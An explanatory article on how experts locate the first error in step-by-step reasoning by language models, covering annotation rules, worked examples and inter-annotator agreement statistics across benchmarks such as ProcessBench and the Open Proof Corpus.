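# How reliably experts locate the first error in long reasoning

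## What it means to locate the first error

First-error localization is the task of finding the earliest wrong step in a piece of step-by-step reasoning. Teachers do something similar when they mark algebra homework, as do referees when they check a proof. In artificial intelligence, it has become a regular job for hired experts. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write out long reasoning before they answer a hard question, and the people who build and test them want to know whether that reasoning is sound. *FaithSieve* (2026), a paper on checking mathematical proofs with the help of formal verification, credits the BIG-Bench Mistake dataset with first posing the task as an evaluation problem.

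### Traces, steps and labels

The expert reads a trace, which is a written chain of reasoning or actions divided into numbered steps. A trace might be a solution to a physics problem or a log of what an AI agent did on a computer. In a solution, the last step normally gives the answer.

Solutions don't always divide naturally into steps. Sometimes researchers tell the model to number its own steps, as Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues did in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of physics solutions. In *ProcessBench* (2025), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues worked with solutions that came in paragraphs. They found that some models wrote paragraphs too short to hold a complete thought, while others put several inferences into one, so they had another model redraw the divisions before the experts started. The divisions matter because the annotator's answer is only a step number.

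An outcome label records only whether the final answer is correct, while a process label records whether each step is correct or where the first error occurs. Outcome labels cost little to produce. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems whose answers are all integers, so a program could compare each answer with the key. They had no reliable program for checking the steps, so they paid people to read them.

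The annotator gets the problem, the trace and usually the correct answer or a worked solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) gave their labelers the correct final answer but withheld worked solutions so as not to tie them to one approach; Uesato's and Zheng's annotators also had worked solutions. The annotator reads the steps in order and judges whether each one holds, given the problem and everything before it. They stop at the first step that fails and record its number, or record that there is no error if they reach the end. Some projects collect more than the step number. Lightman's labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral until they reached a negative one. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of scientific and logical reasoning, three annotators each marked the first erroneous step and recorded the type of error and its cause.

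The first error is the earliest one in the trace, even if a later error caused the wrong final answer. Yeadon and colleagues gave their annotators a made-up example in which, at step 2, a body falls from height 2R instead of the R given in the problem, and step 7 separately uses a wrong displacement that determines the numerical answer. The correct label is step 2. Step 7 is the decisive error, meaning the one that caused the final failure. Identifying it would also require annotators to judge which steps depend on which, and Yeadon and colleagues expected that judgment to be less reliable.

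### A worked example

*ProcessBench* contains 3,400 math solutions written by language models, in which experts with doctoral-level training marked the first error. One problem asks for the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, answered in five steps, which the benchmark numbers 0 to 4.

Step 0 states that cosine repeats every 360°, and step 1 subtracts 360 from 568 to get cos 568° = cos 208°. Both steps are right, but 208 is too large, so the solution still needs an angle in the permitted range with the same cosine. Step 2 correctly states that cosine is symmetric about 180° but writes the symmetry as cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false. In fact, cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. For example, when θ = 30°, cos θ is about 0.87 and cos(180° − θ) is about −0.87. The correct identity for this symmetry is cos θ = cos(360° − θ). Step 2 uses the false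 identity to get cos 208° = cos(−28°). Step 3 rewrites cos(−28°) as cos 28°, since cosine has the same value at an angle and its negative, and step 4 concludes that n = 28.

The correct answer is 360 − 208 = 152. The cosines of 152° and 208° are both about −0.883, while the cosine of 28° is about +0.883. The experts' label for this trace is 2.

| Step | Claim | Valid, given what comes before? | True? |
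|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cos θ = cos(θ + 360°k) for any integer k | yes | yes |
| 1 | cos 568° = cos 208° | yes | yes |
| 2 | cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°) | no | no |
| 3 | cos(−28°) = cos 28° | yes | yes |
| 4 | n = 28 | yes | no |

Suppose the annotator had to judge all five steps. Step 4 is hard to label because n = 28 follows from steps 1 to 3 but is false. Step 3 is hard to label because it states a true identity about an angle that doesn't belong in the solution. Two careful annotators could agree on all the trigonometry and still label these steps differently, if one takes "correct" to mean valid given the premises and the other takes it to mean true (or perhaps useful). Zheng and colleagues give this ambiguity as their reason for asking only for the earliest error.

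Other researchers have treated the steps after the first error inconsistently. Uesato and colleagues labeled every step from the first major mistake onward as incorrect, because their label meant "the steps so far are correct". Under the prompt in *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of open-ended frontier mathematics, a step is also incorrect if it builds on an earlier error. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, treat the correctness of a logical step after an incorrect one as undefined. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*, link each step to the earlier steps it needs. They put valid steps with a wrong premise in a separate category, "accumulation error", which would include step 4 of the cosine trace. They object that earlier work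 discarded everything after the first mistake. This is a fair objection, because the discarded steps would show whether the rest of the solution was sound apart from one bad premise.

All of these schemes nevertheless put the first error in the cosine trace at step 2. As long as every earlier step is true, any step that follows validly from them is also true. The annotator therefore has to choose between the two meanings of "correct" only when a step builds on a false one. However, a step can be true without following from the earlier steps, and annotation rules differ on whether such a gap counts as an error.

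The argument also needs a rule that false facts count as errors. Jacovi and colleagues discuss a trace that puts the population of Texas at 39.53 million and that of California at 39.24 million, and infers that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the inference follows from the figures. An annotator who checks facts marks step 1, while one who checks only the logic finds no error. Jacovi and colleagues split the work into two tasks partly for this reason.

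Stopping at the first error also takes less work. Lightman and colleagues point out that, when there is no easy answer to check, labelers already have to look for the first mistake to decide whether a solution is correct, so asking for its location adds little labor. Stopping there also made it easier to compare outcome and process labels in their experiment. For a correct solution, both labels carry the same information, and for an incorrect one, the process label adds only the position of the first mistake.

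### What the labels are for

One use of locating the first error is to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a trace. Lightman and colleagues built one that estimates the probability that each step is correct, then multiplies those probabilities to score the whole solution. They had another model write many solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. In 2023 this method solved 78.2 percent of a 500-problem sample from MATH, a set of competition problems, and beat a reward model trained only on outcome labels. Lightman and colleagues think process labels worked better because, unlike outcome labels, they identify which step of a failed solution was wrong.

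The advantage had looked smaller a year earlier. On grade-school problems, Uesato and colleagues found that models trained on final answers got nearly as many answers right as models trained on worked solutions (23.5 percent wrong against 22.3, without reward models). Their reasoning differed more. Among solutions with the right answer, 12.4 percent had a faulty step for the best model that learned by reinforcement directly from final answers, compared with 3.8 percent for the best process-based model. But the 12.4 percent is an average over raters. It falls to 2.1 percent if both raters have to see the error, and rises to 22.8 percent if one is enough. Lightman and colleagues attribute the two studies' disagreement over final answers to the much larger amount of supervision in their own, but that doesn't settle which of Uesato's raters were right.

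In training, one mark also determines the labels of many steps. Uesato and colleagues turned annotations of 1,560 solutions into 9,856 step labels by labeling every step before the first major mistake correct and the rest incorrect. If an annotator marked the cosine trace at step 4, where the wrong answer appears, that rule would label steps 2 and 3 correct, and the reward model would be trained to treat a false identity as correct.

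Researchers also use the labels to score models that criticize or monitor reasoning. A critic is a language model told to find faults in a solution. A monitor reads another model's reasoning and flags anything that looks wrong, and researchers have proposed monitors as one layer of oversight for AI systems. Testing either requires a reference standard, the final set of labels that the test treats as correct. The *ProcessBench* preprint (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a critique of the cosine solution by a model called QwQ-32B-Preview. The critic tries θ = 30° in the false identity, finds that the two sides have opposite signs, and answers 2. The critique gets credit because the experts also said 2, and would have counted as a failure if they had said 4.

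Finally, process labels expose answers that are right for the wrong reasons. The crudest cases are easy to spot. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a trace that sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and in the next line gives the correct x = 73. Other cases take some knowledge of the subject to spot. One of Yeadon's questions was, in effect, whether a mute on a violin bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The answer in the trace was "down", on the grounds that an amplitude decreases. The frequency does go down, but the correct argument, that the mute adds mass, does not appear in the trace.

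How often solutions with correct final answers contain errors depends on the problems and on the rules for what counts as an error. Zheng's experts found an error in 3.5 percent of such solutions for grade-school problems and 51.8 percent for Omni-MATH, the hardest of their four sources. The solutions came from open models from 2024, and the rules counted a missing justification as an error if it affected the solution's validity. Yeadon and colleagues, who did not count a missing justification by itself, found an error in 24 of 154 right-answer solutions from three frontier models in 2026. The argument for the answer itself failed in only two of those 24. All these figures come from process labels, so they are only as accurate as the labels.

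### Finding an error, placing it and being right about it

Detection means judging whether a trace contains any error, and localization means naming the step where the first one occurs. *FaithSieve* scores them separately, as "binary accuracy" and "exact accuracy". A reader who knows the answer to the cosine problem is 152 can detect an error without reading any of the five steps. A reader who blames step 4 has detected the error but not located it.

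A method can score well at detecting faulty reasoning without locating any errors. Yeadon and colleagues calculated how well a crude rule would perform on their 237 physics traces by flagging every trace whose final answer differed from the key. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty traces it flags and the share of sound ones it passes, was 0.888, where guessing gives 0.5. The rule cannot identify the faulty step, and it misses every error in traces that reach a correct answer. Even a reader who has detected a fault may be unable to locate it, and Yeadon's annotation rules allow for a wrong answer with no clearly locatable error.

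The other distinction is between reliability, which is whether annotators give the same label, and validity, which is whether that label is right. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, compares a mercury thermometer whose repeated readings stay within 0.1°C with an infrared one whose readings vary by 0.4°C. The mercury thermometer is more reliable, and would remain so even if its scale were printed two degrees too high and every reading were wrong. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, a survey for computational linguists, call reliability a prerequisite for demonstrating validity, but reliability alone does not establish it.

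Experts can also share a faulty answer key. Of the 99 physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had an official answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. Annotators who trust such an answer may look for a mistake in a sound solution and settle on the same step.

Agreement (how often two experts name the same step as the first error) is easier to measure than validity (how often the step an expert names is right). To measure agreement, researchers give two experts the same trace and count the matches, usually with a correction for chance, most commonly kappa. Measuring validity requires a way to establish the truth that doesn't depend on the annotators' opinions. A calculator is enough for the cosine problem, but people hire experts mostly for traces that a calculator can't check.

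## What agreement figures can and cannot show

### Agreement beyond chance

Percent agreement is the share of items, such as proofs, on which two annotators give the same label. It is hard to compare across studies because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Artstein and Poesio describe a case in which one of two labels fits 95 percent of the items. Annotators who assigned the labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 percent of items, so observed agreement of 90 percent would be slightly worse than chance.

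Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With Ao for observed agreement and Ae for the agreement expected by chance, the formula is

κ = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

Cohen estimated Ae from how often each annotator uses each label. Suppose one expert calls 40 of the 100 proofs flawed and the other calls 50 flawed. By chance they would both say "flawed" on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 percent of the proofs and both say "sound" on 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 percent, so Ae is 0.5. Agreement of 0.7 then gives a kappa of 0.4.

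Fleiss's kappa uses the same formula for more than two annotators. Agreement on an item is the share of annotator pairs that match. If c annotators label an item and n_k of them choose label k, that share is Σ n_k(n_k − 1) / [c(c − 1)]. If three annotators answer step 2, step 2 and step 4, one of the three pairs matches, so their agreement is 1/3. Ao is the average agreement over all items. Ae is Σ p_k², where p_k is the share of all judgments, pooled across annotators, that used label k.

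Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do and De are the observed and expected disagreement, and the researcher chooses how much each kind of disagreement counts. If every mismatch counts the same, alpha is almost equal to Fleiss's kappa. Alpha can also be computed when some labels are missing, which helps when no expert has time to read every trace.

Nobody has a good answer to how high these numbers should be. Many computational linguists treat 0.8 as good and 0.67 as enough for tentative conclusions, while on a scale popular in medicine, anything above 0.6 is "substantial". Artstein and Poesio call the choice of threshold "little more than a black art", but they are firm that annotators must work independently, under written instructions that don't change. By that standard, agreement after discussion does not measure reliability. The annotators for *LSR-Ben*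 saw one another's conflicting labels and reasons and could then revise their own, so any consensus they reached partly reflects persuasion.

### When the label is a position

Two people who pick at random among n steps agree with probability 1/n, which is 10 percent for ten steps and 2 percent for fifty. The same raw agreement therefore exceeds chance by more on a longer trace. But this baseline is too low when some steps only restate the problem and no annotator would mark them. If four of the ten steps are like that, six candidates remain and chance agreement is 17 percent. Artstein and Poesio make the general objection that, with a uniform baseline, adding categories nobody uses can raise the coefficient. Estimating the baseline from the labels, as kappa does, is also problematic because step 3 of one trace doesn't correspond to step 3 of another.

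Researchers can also give credit for near misses. *KappaAcc* (Bakeman, 2022), a paper about a program for interpreting kappa, includes a weighting that treats ratings one point apart as agreement. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, agreement rose from 0.434 on the exact step to 0.643 within one step. Part of any such rise comes from chance. On a ten-step trace, two random guesses match exactly 10 percent of the time but fall within one step of each other 28 percent of the time. Correcting for chance at that length lowers 0.434 to 0.37 and 0.643 to 0.50, so the gain shrinks from 21 points to 13.

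When two annotators mark neighboring steps, whether the near miss deserves credit depends on why they differed. They may have seen the same mistake but disagreed about whether it begins where the solution states a formula or where it uses that formula. Or they may have found two unrelated mistakes. Step numbers alone can't distinguish these cases, so it is worth collecting a written explanation with each label.

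The agreement figure also depends on how the text is divided into steps. Suppose an editor merges a ten-step trace into five longer steps, joining 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on. An annotator who marked step 3 now agrees with one who marked step 4, even though neither has read the text differently, but annotators who marked 4 and 5 still disagree.

A more serious mistake is to count each step as a separate item. If two experts mark steps 25 and 26 of a fifty-step trace, they disagree about where the first error is. But if each step is scored as first error or not, the experts match on 48 of 50 steps, or 96 percent. Kappa corrects for this. Chance agreement is also about 96 percent, so kappa is just below zero. Artstein and Poesio give a similar example in which two coders divide a text of 50 utterances into segments. When each coder marks three boundaries and they differ on the position of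 one by a single utterance, they match on 96 percent of utterances and kappa is 0.65. When each marks 19 boundaries, they match on only 88 percent, but kappa is 0.75 because boundaries are no longer rare.

### From agreement to accuracy

Bakeman argues that researchers should ask whether observers are accurate enough, not whether kappa is big enough. A program finds how accurate simulated observers would have to be to produce the same kappa as the real ones. In Bakeman's example, two observers sort 120 events into five categories and agree on 69 percent of them, which gives a kappa of 0.61. Simulated observers need to be 82 percent accurate to produce that kappa.

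The same reasoning works for first errors. Let each of two annotators name the right step with probability a on a trace of n steps. Both are right with probability a². They can also agree by making the same mistake. If wrong choices spread evenly, each wrong step attracts an annotator with probability (1 − a)/(n − 1). Both annotators land on a particular wrong step with the square of that probability, and there are n − 1 wrong steps. Adding the two cases gives

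agreement = a² + (1 − a)² / (n − 1)

If agreement is 0.43, about the level in Yeadon's pilot, and n = 10, each annotator is right with probability a of about 0.65. The probability that at least two of three such annotators are right is a³ + 3a²(1 − a), or about 72 percent. Wrong annotators rarely choose the same step in this model, so when two annotators agree, they are right about 97 percent of the time.

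That last number, which would make agreement very strong evidence, comes entirely from the assumptions. The formula assumes that every trace has exactly one right answer and that the annotators are equally accurate. If the annotation rules leave two steps equally defensible, a has no clear meaning. If one annotator is right 90 percent of the time and the other 47 percent, they would also agree on 43 percent of traces, and a project that trusted them equally would make poor use of the more accurate one.

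The 65 percent estimate also assumes that all traces are equally hard. Suppose instead that the first error is obvious to everyone in 37 percent of traces and annotators guess on the rest. They would still agree 43 percent of the time, but each would be right on only 43 percent of traces. Varying difficulty always makes the estimate too high, because annotators agree so often on the easy traces. Bakeman assumes that real observers were at least as accurate as the simulated ones, which would be false here. Artstein warns more generally that an overall coefficient can hide differences in difficulty between items and differences between annotators.

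The equation also assumes that wrong choices spread evenly, which they won't if some wrong steps are more tempting than others. The step where the wrong answer first appears is a likely example. If every mistake falls on one of two tempting steps, with equal probability, annotators who are right 59 percent of the time would agree with each other as often as annotators who are right 8 percent of the time.

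| Ten-step traces with 43 percent agreement | Each annotator right | At least two of three right |
|---|---|---|
| Equal difficulty, mistakes spread evenly | 65% | 72% |
| 37% of traces obvious, guesses on the rest | 43% | 38% |
| All mistakes split between two tempting steps | 59% or 8% | 63% or 2% |

Finally, the annotators' mistakes have to be independent, meaning that one annotator's mistake on a given trace makes the other's no more or less likely. Shared training or the same misleading answer key would violate this condition.

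### The Open Proof Corpus

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) made this kind of calculation on real data in *The Open Proof Corpus*. They collected 5,062 proofs that six language models had written for 1,010 competition problems, mostly at high-school level. Thirteen judges, who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it, graded the proofs over four weeks. They marked each proof correct or incorrect and wrote a short justification. They could highlight faulty sentences but did not have to name a first error, so the study measures detection only.

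A proof counted as correct if it would earn at least 5 of 7 points in ordinary competition grading, which leaves room for a small computational slip or an edge case that is easy to settle. It counted as incorrect if it called a step trivial when the step wasn't obvious, or generalized from a pattern without proving it. Four experienced judges tried out these rules on about 300 proofs, and the team then revised the instructions. Judges could abstain or mark a verdict as uncertain, and they did so for fewer than 3 percent of the proofs. They judged 43 percent of the proofs correct.

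About 10 percent of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed on 90.4 percent of them, give or take 2.6 points. If the double-graded proofs had the same share of correct ones as the whole corpus, chance agreement was 51 percent and kappa about 0.80. Dekoninck and colleagues then estimated each judge's error rate p from

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

which gives p = 5 percent. This is the formula from the previous section with two possible answers instead of n. They state that it assumes independent judgments. It also assumes that a judge is as likely to reject a sound proof as to pass a flawed one.

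Their own account of the disagreements points the other way. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most came from errors that one judge had overlooked, which clearer instructions could not fix. So consider the extreme case in which judges never reject a sound proof and only miss errors. Two judges then disagree only when a proof is flawed and exactly one of them notices. If 57 percent of proofs are flawed and each judge misses a flaw with probability m, then

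0.096 = 0.57 × 2m(1 − m)

and m is about 9 percent. (The 57 percent is the share that judges called flawed. Adding the flawed proofs they passed would raise it to about 62 percent and lower m to about 8.)

The total share of wrong labels is still about 5 percent, but all of the wrong labels are now on flawed proofs labeled "correct". Flawed proofs make up more than a tenth of the proofs with that label, compared with about 7 percent if judges err equally in both directions. This difference matters to someone who trains a model to imitate the proofs labeled "correct", and 90.4 percent agreement is compatible with either case.

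I would not lean too hard on independence here either.

After the first several hundred proofs, the judges also saw a summary by the model o4-mini that listed up to four possible problems in each proof. Dekoninck and colleagues checked whether this pulled the judges toward o4-mini's own verdicts and found no significant change. But two judges who read the same list may both miss an error it leaves out, and that check would not detect this.

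The corpus was also used to test AI judges. On 292 proofs, the majority vote of five attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the human label 90.8 percent of the time, which Dekoninck and colleagues describe as on par with human performance. But the human figure, 90.4 percent, is how often two judges agreed on a different sample, not how often one judge is correct, which they estimate at about 95 percent. If about 5 percent of the human labels are wrong, even a perfect judge would match them only about 95 percent of the time.

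GPT-5 disagreed with the label on about 27 of the 292 proofs, and about 15 of the labels were probably wrong. If all the wrong labels were among the disagreements, GPT-5's true accuracy was about 96 percent. If GPT-5 repeated all the judges' mistakes, it was about 86 percent. Near the human level, a higher score can therefore mean either that a model judges better or that it repeats more of the judges' mistakes. On 560 undergraduate proofs, GPT-5 matched only 84.0 percent of labels, slightly behind o4-mini at 85.1 percent. The single human figure covers the whole corpus, so it is unclear how much of GPT-5's lower agreement on these proofs comes from the labels. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), which compares newer AI judges by pass/fail agreement, does not name a best model because the leader changes between samples and benchmarks.

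### Errors that everyone overlooks

Suppose three judges read 100 flawed proofs and each misses the flaw in 20. If they miss flaws independently, any two of them agree on about 68 proofs (64 that both catch and 4 that both miss), and a majority vote gets about 90 right. If all three instead miss the same 20, each judge is as accurate as before, but agreement rises to 100 percent and the majority vote gets only 80 right.

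Annotators can agree perfectly on where the first error is and still be wrong. If a trace has a subtle error at step 3 and a glaring one at step 7, annotators who all overlook step 3 will all mark step 7. Checking against the final answer would not expose their mistake, because they are right that the trace is flawed.

Adding annotators of the same kind doesn't make agreement stronger evidence, but adding more varied ones might. Artstein and Poesio compare an optimistic stock analyst, who tends to say "buy", with a pessimistic one, who tends to say "sell". The two agree less often than like-minded analysts would, but when they do agree, it is better evidence. By the same logic, agreement between two physicists from different subfields should count for more than agreement between two students of the same adviser, even if the first pair has the lower kappa.

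### Discarding disputed items

Many projects drop the traces on which annotators can't agree, as *ProcessBench* did with some of its solutions. This removes many bad labels, but it also guarantees perfect agreement on the remaining traces, so their agreement rate is no longer evidence of reliability.

Filtering out disputed traces removes only the mistakes that annotators don't share. Suppose annotators agree on 50 of 100 traces, and on 10 of those 50 they have all overlooked the same thing. Once the disputed half is dropped, these shared mistakes make up 20 percent of the labels instead of 10. The remaining traces are also easier, so a critic tested on them would look better than it is. In the example where 37 percent of traces had an obvious error and annotators guessed on the rest, obvious traces would make up 85 percent of those that two annotators agreed on.

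*LSR-Ben* also excluded solutions with a wrong final answer in which the annotators had found no error. That is sensible for a benchmark, since either the label or the answer key must be wrong. But these are also the rare cases that can reveal an error all the annotators missed, and a count of them would help estimate how often experts miss the same error.

### Estimating each annotator's error rate

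Researchers can estimate how each annotator tends to err instead of counting votes equally or discarding disputed items. The statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed the standard model in 1979 to infer patients' true responses from recorded answers. In this model, each item has a true label that nobody observes, and each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of probabilities for reporting label j when the true label is k. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies the key assumption as independence, which means that, given the true label, one annotator's response carries no information about another's.

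*DAiSEE* (2016), a video dataset with crowdsourced labels for viewers' engagement, describes the procedure in four steps. Start with a best guess at each true label from the annotators' votes. Use those guesses to estimate each annotator's error rates. Use the error rates to recompute the labels, giving more weight to reliable annotators. Repeat until the estimates settle. The probability that an item's true label is k is proportional to

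π_k × θ_1 × θ_2 × … × θ_M

where π_k is the overall frequency of label k and θ_m is the probability that annotator m would give the label they gave if the truth were k.

For example, suppose 57 percent of proofs are flawed. Judges A and B each miss 30 percent of flawed proofs, judge C misses 5 percent, and all three wrongly reject 2 percent of sound ones. If A and B pass a proof and C rejects it, a majority vote would call the proof correct. Under the model, the probability that a proof is flawed and gets these verdicts is 0.57 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.049, and the probability that it is sound and gets them is 0.43 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.008. The proof therefore has an 86 percent chance of being flawed. The chance is high because A and B often pass flawed proofs and C rarely rejects sound ones. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method for annotators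 whose biases differ in this way. It also describes an extension called GLAD, which addresses the problem of uneven traces by making the chance of a correct label depend on both the annotator's ability and the item's difficulty.

The method needs more data than most annotation projects collect. Two judges who give yes-or-no verdicts produce a four-cell table with three free numbers, but the model has five unknowns: the share of flawed proofs and two error rates per judge. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two annotators, both language models, and used 400 human labels to anchor the estimates. The model has even more unknowns when annotators give step numbers. With ten steps and a "no error" option, each annotator's confusion matrix has 110 free entries. A tendency to confuse step 3 with step 4 in one trace also does not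 carry over to the next.

The choice of categories can also be wrong. *AGORA* (2026), which describes a method for combining the scores of AI judges, proves that when quality is continuous, part of the Dawid–Skene model's error remains however many items it is given. Proof grading with a cutoff at 5 of 7 points looks like such a case.

Because the model assumes that annotators err independently, it cannot detect an error that they all miss. It rates the flawed proof as probably sound and raises its estimate of every annotator's accuracy. Correcting this requires some items whose true labels come from another source, such as proofs with planted errors.

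## How annotation rules separate errors from gaps and style

The estimates in the previous section mostly assume that each trace has one correct label. That label depends on the annotation rules, and the main projects wrote different rules. An invented solution to the problem of finding the minimum of x + 4/x for x > 0 shows how much these differences matter.

1. Try x = 1, which gives 6. This doesn't lead anywhere, so use calculus instead.
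2. The function has a minimum for x > 0.
3. Its derivative is 1 − 4/x².
4. For x > 0 the derivative is zero only at x = 2, so the minimum is there.
5. Incidentally, x + 4/x is convex for all nonzero x.
6. The minimum value is 2 + 4/2 = 4.

The answer is right. Step 1 contains a slip, since 1 + 4 = 5, but the solution abandons that attempt. Step 2 is true but not proved. The proof takes one line, because x + 4/x − 4 equals (x − 2)²/x, which is never negative for positive x and is zero at x = 2. Step 5 is false, because the function curves downward for negative x, but the answer doesn't depend on it. Annotators who understand all of this could still put the first error at step 1, 2 or 5, or report no error.

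### Claims without proof

The annotators for *Hard2Verify* would reject step 2 because their instructions require every conclusion to follow from earlier correct steps and count an "unfounded logical leap" as an error. When a solution uses a known theorem, they check that the theorem's conditions hold and that the solution applies it correctly. When a solution claims that a second case works like the first, they must check whether it does. If it does, the step can stand, so vague wording alone is not an error.

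Yeadon and colleagues would accept step 2, because it is plausible and they did not count a missing justification by itself as an error. If a solution skips a derivation and the next step is wrong, their annotators mark that next step.

Zheng and colleagues list four typical kinds of error: mathematical, logical and conceptual mistakes, and missing conditions or justifications that affect the solution's validity. For anything else, they told annotators to rely on their own expertise. It is debatable whether the missing proof in step 2 affects validity. Step 4 relies on the existence of a minimum, but a reader who can supply the proof in a few seconds may think the solution is just as valid without it.

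INSAIT's *How to Use the Grading Tool*, a research institute's guide to grading AI-written proofs, goes into more detail about what a solution may leave out. Graders can pass a proof that skips a step needing little reasoning, but they fail one that leaves out heavy algebra, even if it outlines the method. A proof may cite a theorem without proving it if the grader can find the theorem right away online, for instance on Wikipedia.

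The labelers for PRM800K, the dataset of step labels that Lightman and colleagues released, judged presentation as well as truth. They could label a step positive or neutral only if it was correct, reasonable and free of computations that were hard to verify, so a true statement could get a negative label if it was too hard to check. Lightman and colleagues also define "neutral" in two slightly different ways. The main text of their paper uses it for ambiguous steps, such as subtly misleading ones, while the appendix uses it for correct and reasonable steps that make no progress and treats anything worse as negative. A misleading step could therefore be neutral under the first definition and negative under the second. The neutral label let the researchers postpone the decision about such steps, since they could count them as either positive or negative when they scored solutions.

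Yeadon and colleagues tried to record style separately. In their pilot, annotators also judged the coherence of each trace, but 92.2 percent of the judgments were the same, so the researchers dropped the question.

Gaps can also be hard to locate, because something missing may have no step number. If the solution above left out step 2, it would still rely on a minimum existing, and annotators who noticed the omission could reasonably mark either step 4 or step 6. Under *Hard2Verify*'s convention, annotators mark the last step if the proof as a whole misses a case. If the argument for an intermediate result misses one, they mark the step that states the result.

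### Abandoned attempts and unused claims

People and language models both try approaches that don't work when solving hard problems. None of the projects counts a failed attempt as an error merely because it failed, but they differ in how they treat false statements made during those attempts.

Yeadon and colleagues allow a solution to propose an approach, test it and drop it, but they count an algebra mistake made during the test as an error at the step where it occurs. They also count false remarks that don't affect the answer. Their annotators would therefore mark step 1, or step 5 if step 1 were correct.

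*AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, uses a narrower definition of an error. Language models labeled the steps first, and people then reviewed the labels. According to the models' prompt, a step is an error only if it contains an incorrect claim that either supports a later step toward the answer or appears in the answer itself. By that test, the solution above has no errors. The prompt describes this as the ProcessBench convention, but the definition that Zheng and colleagues published doesn't require an incorrect claim to be used later or appear in the answer. Combining the two datasets would therefore mix labels based on different definitions.

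Which errors annotators count can change a study's results. Of the 24 errors that Yeadon and colleagues found in traces with correct answers, eight were in abandoned attempts or were later repaired, and seven were in supplementary claims. If annotators had ignored these 15, the share of such traces with an error would have fallen from 16 percent to 6 percent, unless some of those traces also contained a later error that mattered. Nobody can do the same calculation for *ProcessBench*, because its annotators did not record error types.

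AI agents often have to explore to learn what an environment allows. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had annotators label each step of a tool-using agent as +1 (correct and useful), 0 (neutral or exploratory) or −1 (incorrect or harmful). A reasonable request to a web page that turns out to be unavailable gets 0, while repeating a failed action without changing the approach gets −1. In their prompt for AI judges, a false statement that nothing later relies on "may" get 0, which leaves the decision to the judge.

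In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) had annotators read failed runs of coding agents and look for the earliest decisive error, defined as the earliest step whose replacement could have made the run succeed. A step counts only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction, not while it is considering several hypotheses, even if some are wrong. This rule is sensible for debugging, but it can be hard to tell when an agent has settled. If an agent suggests at step 12 that the bug is in the parser, reads only parser code from step 15 and edits the parser at step 20, an annotator could defend any of the three steps as the one where it settled.

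### Errors that later steps inherit

The projects that label every step also need a rule for correct reasoning from a false premise. *Hard2Verify* counts it as wrong. Fan and colleagues label every step that depends on a mistake −1 until the agent corrects it or moves on to something unrelated. Zhao and colleagues don't count a later step as an error if it only restates the current position, but they do if it uses the false claim to advance the reasoning. For example, if a model reports a dog bark that isn't on the recording and later picks an answer because of it, both steps are errors.

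Inherited errors come after the original one, so these rules usually don't affect the position of the first error. They can affect it when annotators may excuse a false claim that is never used. Under the test in Zhao and colleagues' prompt, nobody can judge step 1 of the x + 4/x solution without reading the rest, because a later step might use the 6. An annotator who reads in order and stops at the first failure can't apply that test. Fan and colleagues similarly prompt their AI judges to assess each step only on what was known at the time, but the judges have to look ahead to find out whether a false statement is used.

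The table compares the rules. Its last column shows how they apply to the x + 4/x solution, although three of the projects wrote their rules for other kinds of trace.

| Project | True claim without proof | False claim in an abandoned attempt | False claim that nothing uses | Step built on an earlier error | First error in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues | allowed if reasonable and easy to verify | error | error | not labeled | 1 |
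| Zheng and colleagues | error if it affects validity | no specific rule | no specific rule | not labeled | 1, or 2 if the annotator excuses abandoned attempts |
| *Hard2Verify* | error | error | error | error | 1 |
| Yeadon and colleagues | allowed if plausible | error | error | not labeled | 1 |
| Zhao and colleagues | error if the recording does not support a decision | allowed if unused | allowed | error if it advances the mistake | none |
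| Fan and colleagues | neutral if debatable | may be neutral | may be neutral | error until corrected or left behind | none or 1 |
| Wang and colleagues | no specific rule | allowed | allowed unless decisive | only the earliest decisive error counts | none (the rules cover only failed runs) |

None of these sets of rules leads to step 5, but a small change to Yeadon and colleagues' rules would. If they had excused everything in an abandoned attempt, their annotators would have skipped step 1, accepted step 2 as plausible and stopped at step 5. Some of the annotators may well have favored such a rule at first, since the treatment of exploration was the largest source of disagreement when they discussed the pilot.

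### Three sources of disagreement

Suppose one annotator marks step 1 and another marks step 2. The second may not have checked the arithmetic in step 1, or may have seen the slip and assumed that abandoned attempts don't count. A third annotator, whose rules excuse abandoned attempts and unused remarks, may report no error because they noticed the missing proof in step 2 but considered it unnecessary. These three causes, an oversight, an unclear rule and a difference in standards of rigor, call for different remedies, but the step numbers alone are not enough to identify the cause.

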